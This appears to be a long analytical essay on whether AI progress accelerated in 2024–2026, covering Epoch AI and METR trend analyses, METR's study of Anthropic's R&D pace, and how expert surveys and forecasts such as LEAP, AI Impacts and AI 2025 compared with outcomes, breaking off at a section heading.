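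Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) adds a stricter test. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early scores, used each to predict the later ones, then added one more score and repeated the process. They judged the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the following six months. They also checked whether removing any single model would change which curve predicted best, and whether the result held after they corrected for companies' more frequent releases, which can look like faster progress.

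Three of the four measures tested had sped up: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Overall, the best fit was two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On the capabilities index, Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models improve by 14 points a year and the rest by 6. But several upward curves predicted nearly as well, so the data show a speed-up but not its exact form.

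The fourth measure, built from WeirdML's unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, unlike in the conditions under which companies train them. That may be why the measure showed no speed-up, but it also had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, which could have been too little to detect a real change. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where training with automatic checking works best.

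The date of the change is less certain than its existence. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024, when the pace went from about 8 points a year to 15, and a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons to October 2024. The first reasoning models came out in September, five months after the bend in the index. If the scores actually jumped in September, a fitted line that can bend but not jump would have to start rising faster before then. A bend from 8 to 15 points a year in April puts the line 2.9 points above the old trend by September, and o1-mini scored about 4 points above the old line for non-reasoning models. A faster pace from April and a jump in September would therefore produce much the same data.

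A breakpoint test needs data from after the change, so it recognises a new pace late. Suppose the index has been rising by 14 points a year and a new record misses the trend by about 2.3 points on average, which combines the usual scatter with measurement error. The table shows how long a faster pace must last before a typical record is two standard deviations above the old line:

| New pace | Extra gain per month | Time until one record stands out |
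|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times the old | 0.35 points | 13 months |
| 1.5 times the old | 0.58 points | 8 months |
| 2 times the old | 1.2 points | 4 months |
| 3 times the old | 2.3 points | 2 months |

Several records together would reveal the change sooner, and revisions to the index could hide a change or create the appearance of one. Claude Fable 5.2 is roughly 2 to 3.5 points above the trend, less than the 4.7 points this test requires. Whether the pace has doubled hardly matters for the very next model, because doubling it adds only 2 points to the forecast over an average gap of 53 days.

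### METR's study of Anthropic

A company can see a change of pace before outsiders because it has scores for models it has not released. METR sent staff to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to look for such a change. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

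METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which the company calls AECI:

| Analysis of AECI scores | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
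|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The choice of analysis therefore matters more than the statistical error. At 1.1, there would be almost nothing to explain. METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

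METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, though much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine them.

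Much of the case for a faster pace rests on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could show a single step up at Claude Mythos with no change in the underlying pace. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out because their scores keep rising steeply afterwards. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the scores quite well. METR's data are therefore evidence against a jump alone, but they aren't enough to determine how much of the gain came from a jump and how much from a faster pace.

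The result changed expectations even among people who follow the field closely. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The weighting used for Opus 4.6 applies here too. The estimate is 1.9, but another reasonable analysis lowers it to 1.4, so someone with Greenblatt's forecast should raise that forecast, but probably not all the way to 1.9.

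### What might be driving the faster pace

Three explanations are in circulation, and they make different predictions:

| Explanation | Anthropic's pace from here | Other developers | Where the gains appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| More reinforcement learning | Falls back once this stage takes a large share of training | Each has one such period, at its own time | Mostly tasks with checkable answers |
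| A larger model | Returns to the old pace, from a higher level | No change until they build one | Most kinds of task |
| AI speeding up AI research | Keeps rising as the models improve | They speed up as their own in-house models improve | Wherever researchers use it |

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of the current increase in the pace of progress. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, AI would be adding 0.8 times the old pace, and without it Anthropic would still be moving at 1.2 times the old pace. METR thought other factors mattered more than AI assistance in late 2025, when the acceleration began. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause.

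Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* offers some direct evidence that AI helps the company's engineers. It reports that they each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but adds that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. More code also doesn't necessarily mean better models. The figure is compatible with either a doubled pace of research or a much smaller change.

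nostalgebraist proposed the reinforcement-learning explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, while discussing METR's study in November 2026. The 2024 speed-up came mainly from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change that year, but their pace of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company has doubled its pace once, rather than the whole frontier doubling its pace twice, so the later break may be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic a year or more after OpenAI. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 break, because agents were then too weak.

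This kind of shift can make a total speed up even when none of its parts does. Todd gives an example from AI companies' revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined growth rate climbed towards tenfold as Anthropic's share increased. On the Epoch index, OpenAI set ten of the thirteen records up to June 2026 and Anthropic set only the last, so the frontier mostly reflected OpenAI's progress until Anthropic caught up.

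OpenAI's recent scores give nostalgebraist some support. Its best model scored 161.7 in April 2026 and about 171 in November, after a rough correction for revisions to the index. That gain is equivalent to about 17 points a year, not far above the usual 14. If AI assistance had doubled the pace of research everywhere, OpenAI should have gained more, but two noisy scores are weak evidence.

The size of Anthropic's earlier gains is harder to explain this way. dprkay puts the current AECI trend at 29 points a year. Dividing that by METR's speed-up factor of 1.9 gives about 15 points a year for the earlier period, which matches Epoch's figure for the whole frontier after the 2024 speed-up. A company that had not yet gained from reinforcement learning should have improved by closer to 8 points a year. The comparison is loose because a point on Anthropic's index may not equal a point on Epoch's.

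The jump at Mythos could be due to a larger model. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview with about 10^27 operations. That is roughly on the industry's long-term trend, but it may have been a big increase for Anthropic, whose leaked plans described a new tier above its Opus models. If size explains the jump, progress should slow again in later models. The steep rise of the internal models since then and METR's finding on computation both count against size as the whole explanation.

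Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers what the faster pace would imply, if it is real, depending on how much AI contributed to it. He describes a loop in which better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Someone who thinks AI contributed a lot should conclude that the first link is strong, while someone who thinks it contributed little should conclude that research effort yields more progress than expected, which strengthens the last link. Computation might still limit how much the extra labour adds to total effort. A doubling of pace without faster growth in computation rules out the strictest version of this limit, but not one that takes effect later.

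In early 2026, after METR's new task set had steepened the trend, a forecaster on LessWrong used the reinforcement-learning explanation to predict that the pace would begin to slow that year and return to a seven-month doubling time in 2027. Companies had been able to multiply their spending on reinforcement learning quickly because it started so small, but once it made up a sizeable share of total spending, it could grow only as fast as the total. Even after the slowdown, two years of doubling every 3.5 months would leave horizons about ten times as long as the older trend implied.

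The slowdown that the forecaster expected had not appeared by November 2026. METR's doubling time was 3.6 months, almost exactly the pace that the forecaster had expected to end, and the Epoch index was slightly above its trend. Another year of doubling every 3.6 months would multiply horizons by ten, while a return to doubling every seven months would multiply them by about three. METR could measure that difference if it can build long enough tasks.

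## Why polls and expert panels go out of date

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on political and economic questions) and members of the public to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 3.1 hours. That was already above the public's median forecast and within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports both the forecasts and METR's estimate.

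The question belonged to the eighth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute started in the summer of 2025. The institute sends the panel new questions about once a month and repeats some of them later. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public as respondents. Of the experts, 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were research staff at policy think tanks. That mix suits a panel that also answers questions about jobs, energy and medicine. But if Wave 8 had a similar mix, more than half of the experts who answered the question about METR's software tasks were economists or policy researchers.

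### The pace behind the medians

Growth from 1.5 hours to 3.4 is 1.18 doublings, and the survey opened 8.4 months before the end of the year. The median expert therefore expected a doubling time of about seven months:

8.4 / log₂(3.4 / 1.5) = 7.1 months

That is METR's original figure for the whole period since 2019, although its January update had already put the pace for recent models at roughly three to four months. The median was also low because it started from an old record. These are the horizons that each combination implies for 31 December 2026:

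| Horizon on 20 April 2026 | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours (the record given in the survey) | 3.4 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 3.1 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) | 7.1 hours | 13 hours |

The old starting point and the slow trend each lowered the forecast by about a factor of two. Correcting both would probably have made the forecast too high, because Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend when it appeared. METR's 50% horizon for that model was about five times its 80% horizon. If the same ratio holds for the 50% horizon of 27 hours that METR measured in November, the 80% horizon was about 5 hours. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed, but 5 hours is above all three medians and far below 13.

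Most respondents could not have known the newer starting point. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, says models had passed 3 hours by April, but METR did not publish its figure until 8 May. Only panelists who answered in the last three days of the survey could have used it, yet the published median combines their answers with the earlier ones.

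Using the slow trend was more of a choice. Its seven-month figure is the best known, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (July 2026) still gives it as the rate since 2019, with "possible acceleration in 2024". Using it in April was also defensible, because a longer series contains more data and the recent speed-up might have been a temporary gain from reinforcement learning. Todd describes facing the same difficulty in early 2025. He couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast a number halfway between the two trends, but progress followed the faster one.

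Todd, a member of the panel, forecast 6 hours for the end of 2026, with a range of about 5 to 9. Growth from 1.5 hours to 6 is two doublings in 8.4 months, which is close to the recent pace. The panel's median doesn't show that anyone held this view, because it would have been the same if the upper half had all answered 3.6 hours or all answered 10. Still, the well-informed minority is much easier to identify afterwards than beforehand. In a panel of several hundred people, some will be right by luck, and Todd admits that his earlier benchmark forecasts were much too slow.

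The panel's answers to a second question look stranger. The institute also asked when a model would first reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The table compares the pace that each group's median implies for 2026 with the pace it implies afterwards, taking the middle of the year named:

| Group | End of 2026 | Doubling time until then | Eight hours reached in | Doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
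| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months | 2030 | 34 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months | 2028 | 15 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months | 2037 | 89 months |

At the pace the experts expected for 2026, models would reach eight hours by the autumn of 2027. Their answer instead requires progress to become almost five times slower as soon as 2026 ends. The median respondent may differ between the two questions, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap in all three groups. Perhaps many panelists extended a trend for the first question and used intuition for the second, because eight hours sounds like a full day's work. Some may also have doubted that METR would have enough long tasks to measure eight hours, which was a reasonable concern in May.

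### How much happens before publication

The Forecasting Research Institute published the Wave 8 results on 2 June 2026, 43 days after the first panelists could answer. Records on the Epoch Capabilities Index came every 53 days on average up to that June. If they arrive at random, the chance that none arrives in t days is:

P(no new record) = e^(−t / 53)

For 43 days this is 44%, so the odds are slightly in favour of at least one new record before anyone outside reads the results. Applied to other surveys, the formula gives:

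| Survey | First answers | Published | Delay | Chance of no new record | Expected rise in the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP Wave 8 | 20 April 2026 | 2 June 2026 | 43 days | 44% | 1.6 points |
| LEAP Wave 2 | 18 August 2025 | 10 November 2025 | 84 days | 20% | 3.2 points |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | September 2026 | about 21 months | almost zero | about 24 points |

Assuming that records arrive at random overstates a survey's chance of finishing before the next one. Real records have come at more even intervals, with fewer long gaps than chance would produce. Only 29% of the days on which a survey could have opened between o1-mini and Claude Fable 5 began a 43-day stretch without a new record, and only 5% began an 84-day stretch without one.

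A record-setting model, GPT-5.5 Pro, did come out during Wave 8, three days after it opened. Claude Fable 5 followed a week after the institute published the results. Wave 2 is a borderline case because Epoch's data date GPT-5 Pro to October 2025, when developers got access, but ChatGPT users had had it since 7 August, before the wave opened. A delay of 43 days accounts for only 1.6 index points, which is less than the error in a single model's score. The starting point and the choice of trend added far more error to the Wave 8 forecast than the delay in publishing it.

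### A survey published 21 months later

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys of AI researchers. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 participants in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024. Grace (2025) still described the latest results as "coming soon" in *FAQ* at the end of October 2025, and AI Impacts posted the report in September 2026, about 21 months after the survey.

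The index rises by about 24 points in that time, more than the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. OpenAI released the full o1 to ChatGPT users on 5 December 2024 and to developers on 17 December, so the researchers could have tried it for a few weeks at most. By the end of September 2026, thirteen more models had set records. The researchers' opinions of "current AI" in that survey are therefore about systems that few people would now choose to use.

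The survey was also far off on mathematics. Todd reports that the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. OpenAI used AI to solve one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, in September 2026, the month AI Impacts posted the report. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

The forecast was already 28 years too late when the researchers made it, so the delay did not cause that error. But the delay did hide how quickly expert opinion was moving. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts for the probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially assist in solving one. They gave 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to a news summary by Victoria Bazir, which puts their median date before 2040. The two results are not strictly comparable, because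 "substantially assist" is an easier condition and the respondents were different people. But a shift of well over a decade is large enough to suggest that the AI Impacts answer was out of date a year before it was published.

The survey was still designed carefully. For the 2023 round, which Grace says was very similar, AI Impacts wrote to every author it could reach from six leading publication venues, about 20,000 people. It paid participants and kept the invitation vague so that strong views on AI risk would have less influence on who took part. About 15% responded, compared with 4% in another recent survey of similar size. To fit in more questions, AI Impacts shows most of them to a random 5 to 50% of respondents. If that also holds for 2024, the 2054 median comes from between 79 and 790 of the 1,580 respondents. Because the selection is random, this adds noise but no bias.

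These precautions help the sample represent AI researchers, but they cannot make those researchers good at forecasting, and Grace doesn't claim they do. She recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates. She argues they are still worth collecting because every AI policy depends on someone's guess about the future, usually an unstated one.

Research of this kind is often published slowly. *Forecasting AI Progress* describes a survey from late 2019, which was also sent to people who had answered AI Impacts' first survey. The paper is dated June 2022, about two and a half years later. Such a delay mattered less when AI capabilities advanced slowly.

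### Disagreement and doubt

When a panel's forecasts are widely spread, the panelists may disagree with one another, or each may be unsure, or both. A survey can separate the two if it asks every panelist for a range as well as a best guess. The institute does this for some questions by asking for the values to which a panelist gives a 25%, 50% and 75% chance. An analyst fits a distribution to each person's answers, pools the distributions with equal weight, and splits the variance of the pool:

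Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | i)] + Var(E[Y | i])

Y is the quantity the panel is forecasting, and i is a panelist picked at random. The first term is the average variance of the panelists' individual forecasts, which measures their doubt. The second is the variance of their central forecasts, which measures their disagreement.

Suppose three forecasters with invented answers predict how far the 80% horizon will grow from 1.5 hours:

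| Forecaster | Expected growth | Resulting horizon | Own standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 doubling | 3 hours | 0.5 doublings |
| B | 1 doubling | 3 hours | 0.5 doublings |
| C | 2.5 doublings | 8.5 hours | 1 doubling |

The three forecasts have variances of 0.25, 0.25 and 1, which average 0.5. Their central values average 1.5 doublings, and the squared distances from that average are also 0.25, 0.25 and 1, which average 0.5. Adding the two averages gives a total variance of 1, half of it from disagreement. The spread of the central forecasts alone gives a standard deviation of 0.71 doublings, compared with the pooled figure of 1. A reader who saw only the median of 3 hours would not know about C's forecast.

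Bazir reports that 51% of the variance in LEAP's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts. If that is typical, full agreement would remove only about half of the variance. New evidence ought to reduce that half first. A measured horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes in May should have moved A and B a lot and C hardly at all.

Disagreement persists even when everyone has the same information about the system. Before running the experiments in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the researchers polled twelve of the coauthors. Each received full details of the scaffold and was asked about frontier agents "as of June 2026", which removes much of the usual confusion about which model and setup a question refers to. Two coauthors put the chance that the agent's paper would meet the highest standard at 10% or less, five at 20–30%, four at 40–60% and one at 95%.

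A forecast of probability p for a yes-or-no event has a variance of p × (1 − p), so the variance in this poll can be split in the same way. If we take the middle of each range, and 10% for the lowest, only about a fifth of the variance comes from disagreement. The share is this small, even with answers as far apart as 10% and 95%, because most of the coauthors were fairly unsure, and uncertainty about a yes-or-no event is greatest at 50%. A share like LEAP's 51% therefore depends on the mix of questions and shouldn't be used as a general measure of how divided a field is.

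### When the wording produces the number

LEAP's first full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), included three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. The institute presented the experts' average answers as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the institute had posted *Introducing LEAP*, objected that these were at most the chances that each scenario would match reality best among the three, not the chances that it would come true.

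The difference matters because a detailed scenario can be the closest of three and still be wrong in most of its details. The answers to a forced choice between three descriptions also have to add up to 100%, even if a respondent thinks none of them is likely. The institute accepted the objection and promised to correct the wording in a future version of the report.

The same commenter raised another problem, with less confidence. The question asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in December 2030. A panelist who is sure that 30% will choose rapid progress and 70% moderate would answer 30% for rapid progress, and so would one who sees a 30% chance that everyone will choose it. The first thinks rapid progress has no chance of winning the vote and the second gives it a 30% chance, so the average answer can't be read as a probability without knowing how the panelists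 understood the question. The objection seems right given the question's wording, whatever the respondents had in mind.

Wave 8 has a milder version of the same difficulty. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and 2050 as the median year if that happened. Many readers will remember the date but forget that it is conditional. The unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). The experts' conditional figures were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the unconditional median would be around 2057, though this is only approximate because it combines medians from separate questions. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, complained of a similar loss between report and summary in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, which concerns LEAP's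 fifth wave.

Wording has had even larger effects in the AI Impacts surveys. In 2023, the surveyed researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about all occupations becoming fully automatable, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. It is hard to see why the last occupation would take another 69 years to become automatable if machines were already better and cheaper at every task in it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the risk that researchers who take part are unusually optimistic about their field.

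The 2054 date for a famous mathematics problem has the same flaw. "Every task" includes mathematics, so it should not come before that problem is solved, yet the date respondents gave for it in 2023 is seven years earlier. The answers come from different years and partly different people, but they still suggest that respondents react to each description separately, without one consistent picture of progress.

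### Asking the same people again

A single survey reveals little about how opinion is changing. The median date for machines doing every task moved 13 years earlier between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2060 to 2047. AI Impacts also invited people from six publication venues in 2023, up from two in 2022. The questions were almost identical, which makes the comparison better than most, but part of the shift could come from asking different people.

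LEAP avoids this by going back to the same panel. In the first wave, in the summer of 2025, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The institute repeated the question in Wave 8, and these are the average expected levels:

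| Group | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The figures for experts and superforecasters come from the 264 of them who answered both times. Keeping the people the same makes a small change much easier to detect, since someone who was more impressed by AI than average in 2025 probably still was in 2026. If answers have a standard deviation of σ and the two answers of one person have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the average change among n people is:

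standard error = σ × √(2 × (1 − ρ) / n)

For two separate groups of n people, ρ is zero. If n is 200, σ is 1 level and ρ is 0.7 for a panel, all assumed for illustration, the standard error is 0.10 levels for separate groups and 0.055 for the panel. A rise of 0.20 levels would be two standard errors for separate groups and almost four for the panel.

A panel also shows how individuals' answers change, which two surveys of different people could not. Over nine months, about 74% of the 264 people stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. Some of these larger changes must come from people answering slightly carelessly on one of the two occasions. The shift among superforecasters is clearer. Their most common choice for the likeliest level went from a technology of the decade in Wave 1 to a technology of the century by Wave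 8.

This is the best argument for panels, and the failure of the 3.4-hour forecast doesn't weaken it. A trend line would have been a better source for the horizon in December 2026, but it could not have shown that superforecasters had moved about twice as far as experts towards expecting large effects from AI.

### What lasts

Opinions about how important AI will be go out of date slowly. Over roughly those nine months, the record on the Epoch index rose by about 12 points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, while the experts' average on Silver's scale moved by a fifth of a level. The order of the groups also stayed the same, with experts highest and the public lowest. The order in which respondents expect AI to master different tasks is more likely to go out of date, because one new training method can bring a whole class of tasks forward by decades, as the mathematics question showed.

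Answers about values last longer still, since no test result can make them false. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A new model might change some of their minds. In Wave 8, 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, and that gap is likely to persist through several model releases.

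The reasons given for a forecast can be more useful than the forecast itself, because readers can later test them or use them to revise the numbers. They can't do either with a median alone. Seven of the twelve coauthors polled about research agents thought that if the agent fell short, the cause would be creativity and judgment, and only one expected it to be poor execution. Readers can check that against a later agent, even after the probabilities are no longer meaningful. Todd explained that he had averaged two trends, so a reader can redo his early forecasts using only the faster one.

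### Bringing an old forecast up to date

To interpret a poll, a reader needs to know the date of the fieldwork, the period in which people answered, and the best model they could have used then. The publication date can be badly misleading. A reader who took the AI Impacts report as a picture of opinion in September 2026 would attribute to researchers views they formed before o3, GPT-5 or any of the Claude Fable models.

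Even forecasts with a clear date can go out of date within weeks. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029, meaning roughly an AI so good that a company would sooner lose all its human researchers than do without it. By 10 November, after METR's study of Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all of the project's forecasters, including Kokotajlo, thought it would probably arrive in 2027. A small group can make such a revision in days, rather than the months a panel needs. But Lifland and colleagues warned that the modelling might contain errors because they had hurried, and the revision depends heavily on METR's uncertain guess about how much AI had contributed.

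For a forecast about a measured quantity, the repair is to replace the starting point and then decide whose pace to believe. The experts' answer of 2030 for an eight-hour horizon shows how. From 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 8 hours in the middle of 2030 is 2.4 doublings in about 50 months, or 21 months for each. From Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours, only 1.37 doublings remain:

| Doubling time from 8 May 2026 | Source of the doubling time | Eight hours reached in |
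|---|---|---|
| 21 months | The experts' answer to this question | September 2028 |
| 7.1 months | The experts' answer for the end of 2026 | March 2027 |
| 3.6 months | METR's November estimate | October 2026 |

Updating only the starting point brings the date forward by almost two years, even with the experts' expected pace unchanged. If the 80% horizon was about 5 hours in November, the date in the fastest row has already proved too early. From 5 hours, 0.68 doublings remain, which would take until early February 2027 at METR's pace and until mid-April at the pace the experts expected for 2026.

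## How accurate past forecasts have been

Many AI forecasts have now passed their target dates, and their accuracy has been mixed. On FrontierMath, one large survey came within a point of the actual score, while a panel of prominent experts expected progress to come years later than it did.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

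Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst scores 1, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. Exaggerating makes the expected score worse. Someone who thinks an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 from answering 70%, but 0.30 from answering 100%.

The AI 2025 survey, run by the website AI Digest, had three questions of this kind with a clear result. They asked whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of certain dangers from its models during 2025. The scores here are for the median answers:

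| Would OpenAI raise its risk rating? | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, from medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy, from low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |

The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, although two of the three answers leaned the right way. The weapons question accounts for the poor score. According to Epoch AI's review of the survey, respondents doubted that models could give people with basic training meaningful help towards such weapons. Three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters on, but they show how much one confident mistake can worsen a Brier score.

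For quantities, forecasters often give an interval, and the simplest check is coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. If the forecasters are well calibrated, about 80% of their 80% intervals should contain it. But coverage ignores width, and an interval from 0% to 100% contains every possible test score. The interval score charges for both width and misses:

interval score = width + (2 / α) × distance from the interval to the outcome

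The distance is zero if the interval contains the outcome, and α is the probability left outside the interval, which is 0.2 for an 80% interval. If the outcome is 72.6%, an interval from 40% to 80% scores 40. An interval from 55% to 65% ends 7.6 points below the outcome and scores 10 + 10 × 7.6, or 86. Lower scores are better, so the wide interval does better here.

### The AI 2025 survey

The survey drew 421 respondents, mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Respondents began answering in December 2024, and the questions were about the end of 2025. Most said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

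| Question | Baseline | Median forecast | Outcome | Coverage of 80% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
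| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The median benchmark forecasts were good overall. The main exception was Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. In log-odds, Cybench scores rose almost twice as much as the median respondent expected. Some respondents didn't extrapolate the trend at all, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 7 points too high, about as large an error in log-odds as the 13-point miss on OSWorld.

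Two of the trend forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues, 66% on Cybench and 0.73 on RE-Bench for January 2026, were too low. The survey's forecast was much closer on RE-Bench and slightly worse on Cybench. The RE-Bench result is somewhat uncertain because it comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and other models might have done better.

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, months before its release, and the best score jumped from 2% to 24% while the survey was still open. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was about 30% below the final result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. The AI Futures Project counted 138 entrants before the announcement and 275 after. Combining the two groups cancelled much of the error and gave 40%. OpenAI reported the 24% itself, whereas the final 40.7% came from Epoch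 AI, whose own best score for o3 was 18.7%.

Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the respondents' 80% intervals contained the outcome. This is limited evidence of good calibration, because all the respondents were forecasting the same five numbers, which makes it closer to five tests than to several hundred. Intervals were also optional, and the respondents who gave them, fewer than half, may have been more careful than the rest. When Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, tested his own readers, their 90% intervals were far too narrow.

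The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9. About half of that error came from the survey itself, whose baseline used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The true figure for the end of the year was about $6.4 billion, or 1.36 times as much. The rest came from growth. The median respondent expected revenue to multiply by 3.4, and from the corrected baseline it multiplied by almost 4.8. The two errors multiply to give the whole miss:

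(6.4 / 4.7) × (4.75 / 3.4) ≈ 1.9

Cotra finished third in the survey. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had predicted revenue of only $17 billion, almost as low as the median forecast. Unlike the median benchmark forecasts, which were mostly too low, hers were too high on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, which she had forecast about a week before the o3 announcement.

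### The 2026 edition so far

The AI Futures Project and AI Digest stopped taking answers for the 2026 edition on 25 January 2026. It covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research. The final scores will not be available until the end of the year.

Forecasts of the same kind, made at about the same time, already look too low. In January, Cotra predicted a top score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about 80% on FrontierMath, and a yearly revenue rate of $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December. The index record now stands at 174, or around 171 or 172 without the autumn's revisions. FrontierMath scores had reached 94% by September, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at $100 billion by July. She had been too high on benchmarks the year before, so anyone who had corrected her new forecasts downwards for that would have made them worse. (By March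 she had also raised her time-horizon forecast several times over.)

### Todd's scorecard

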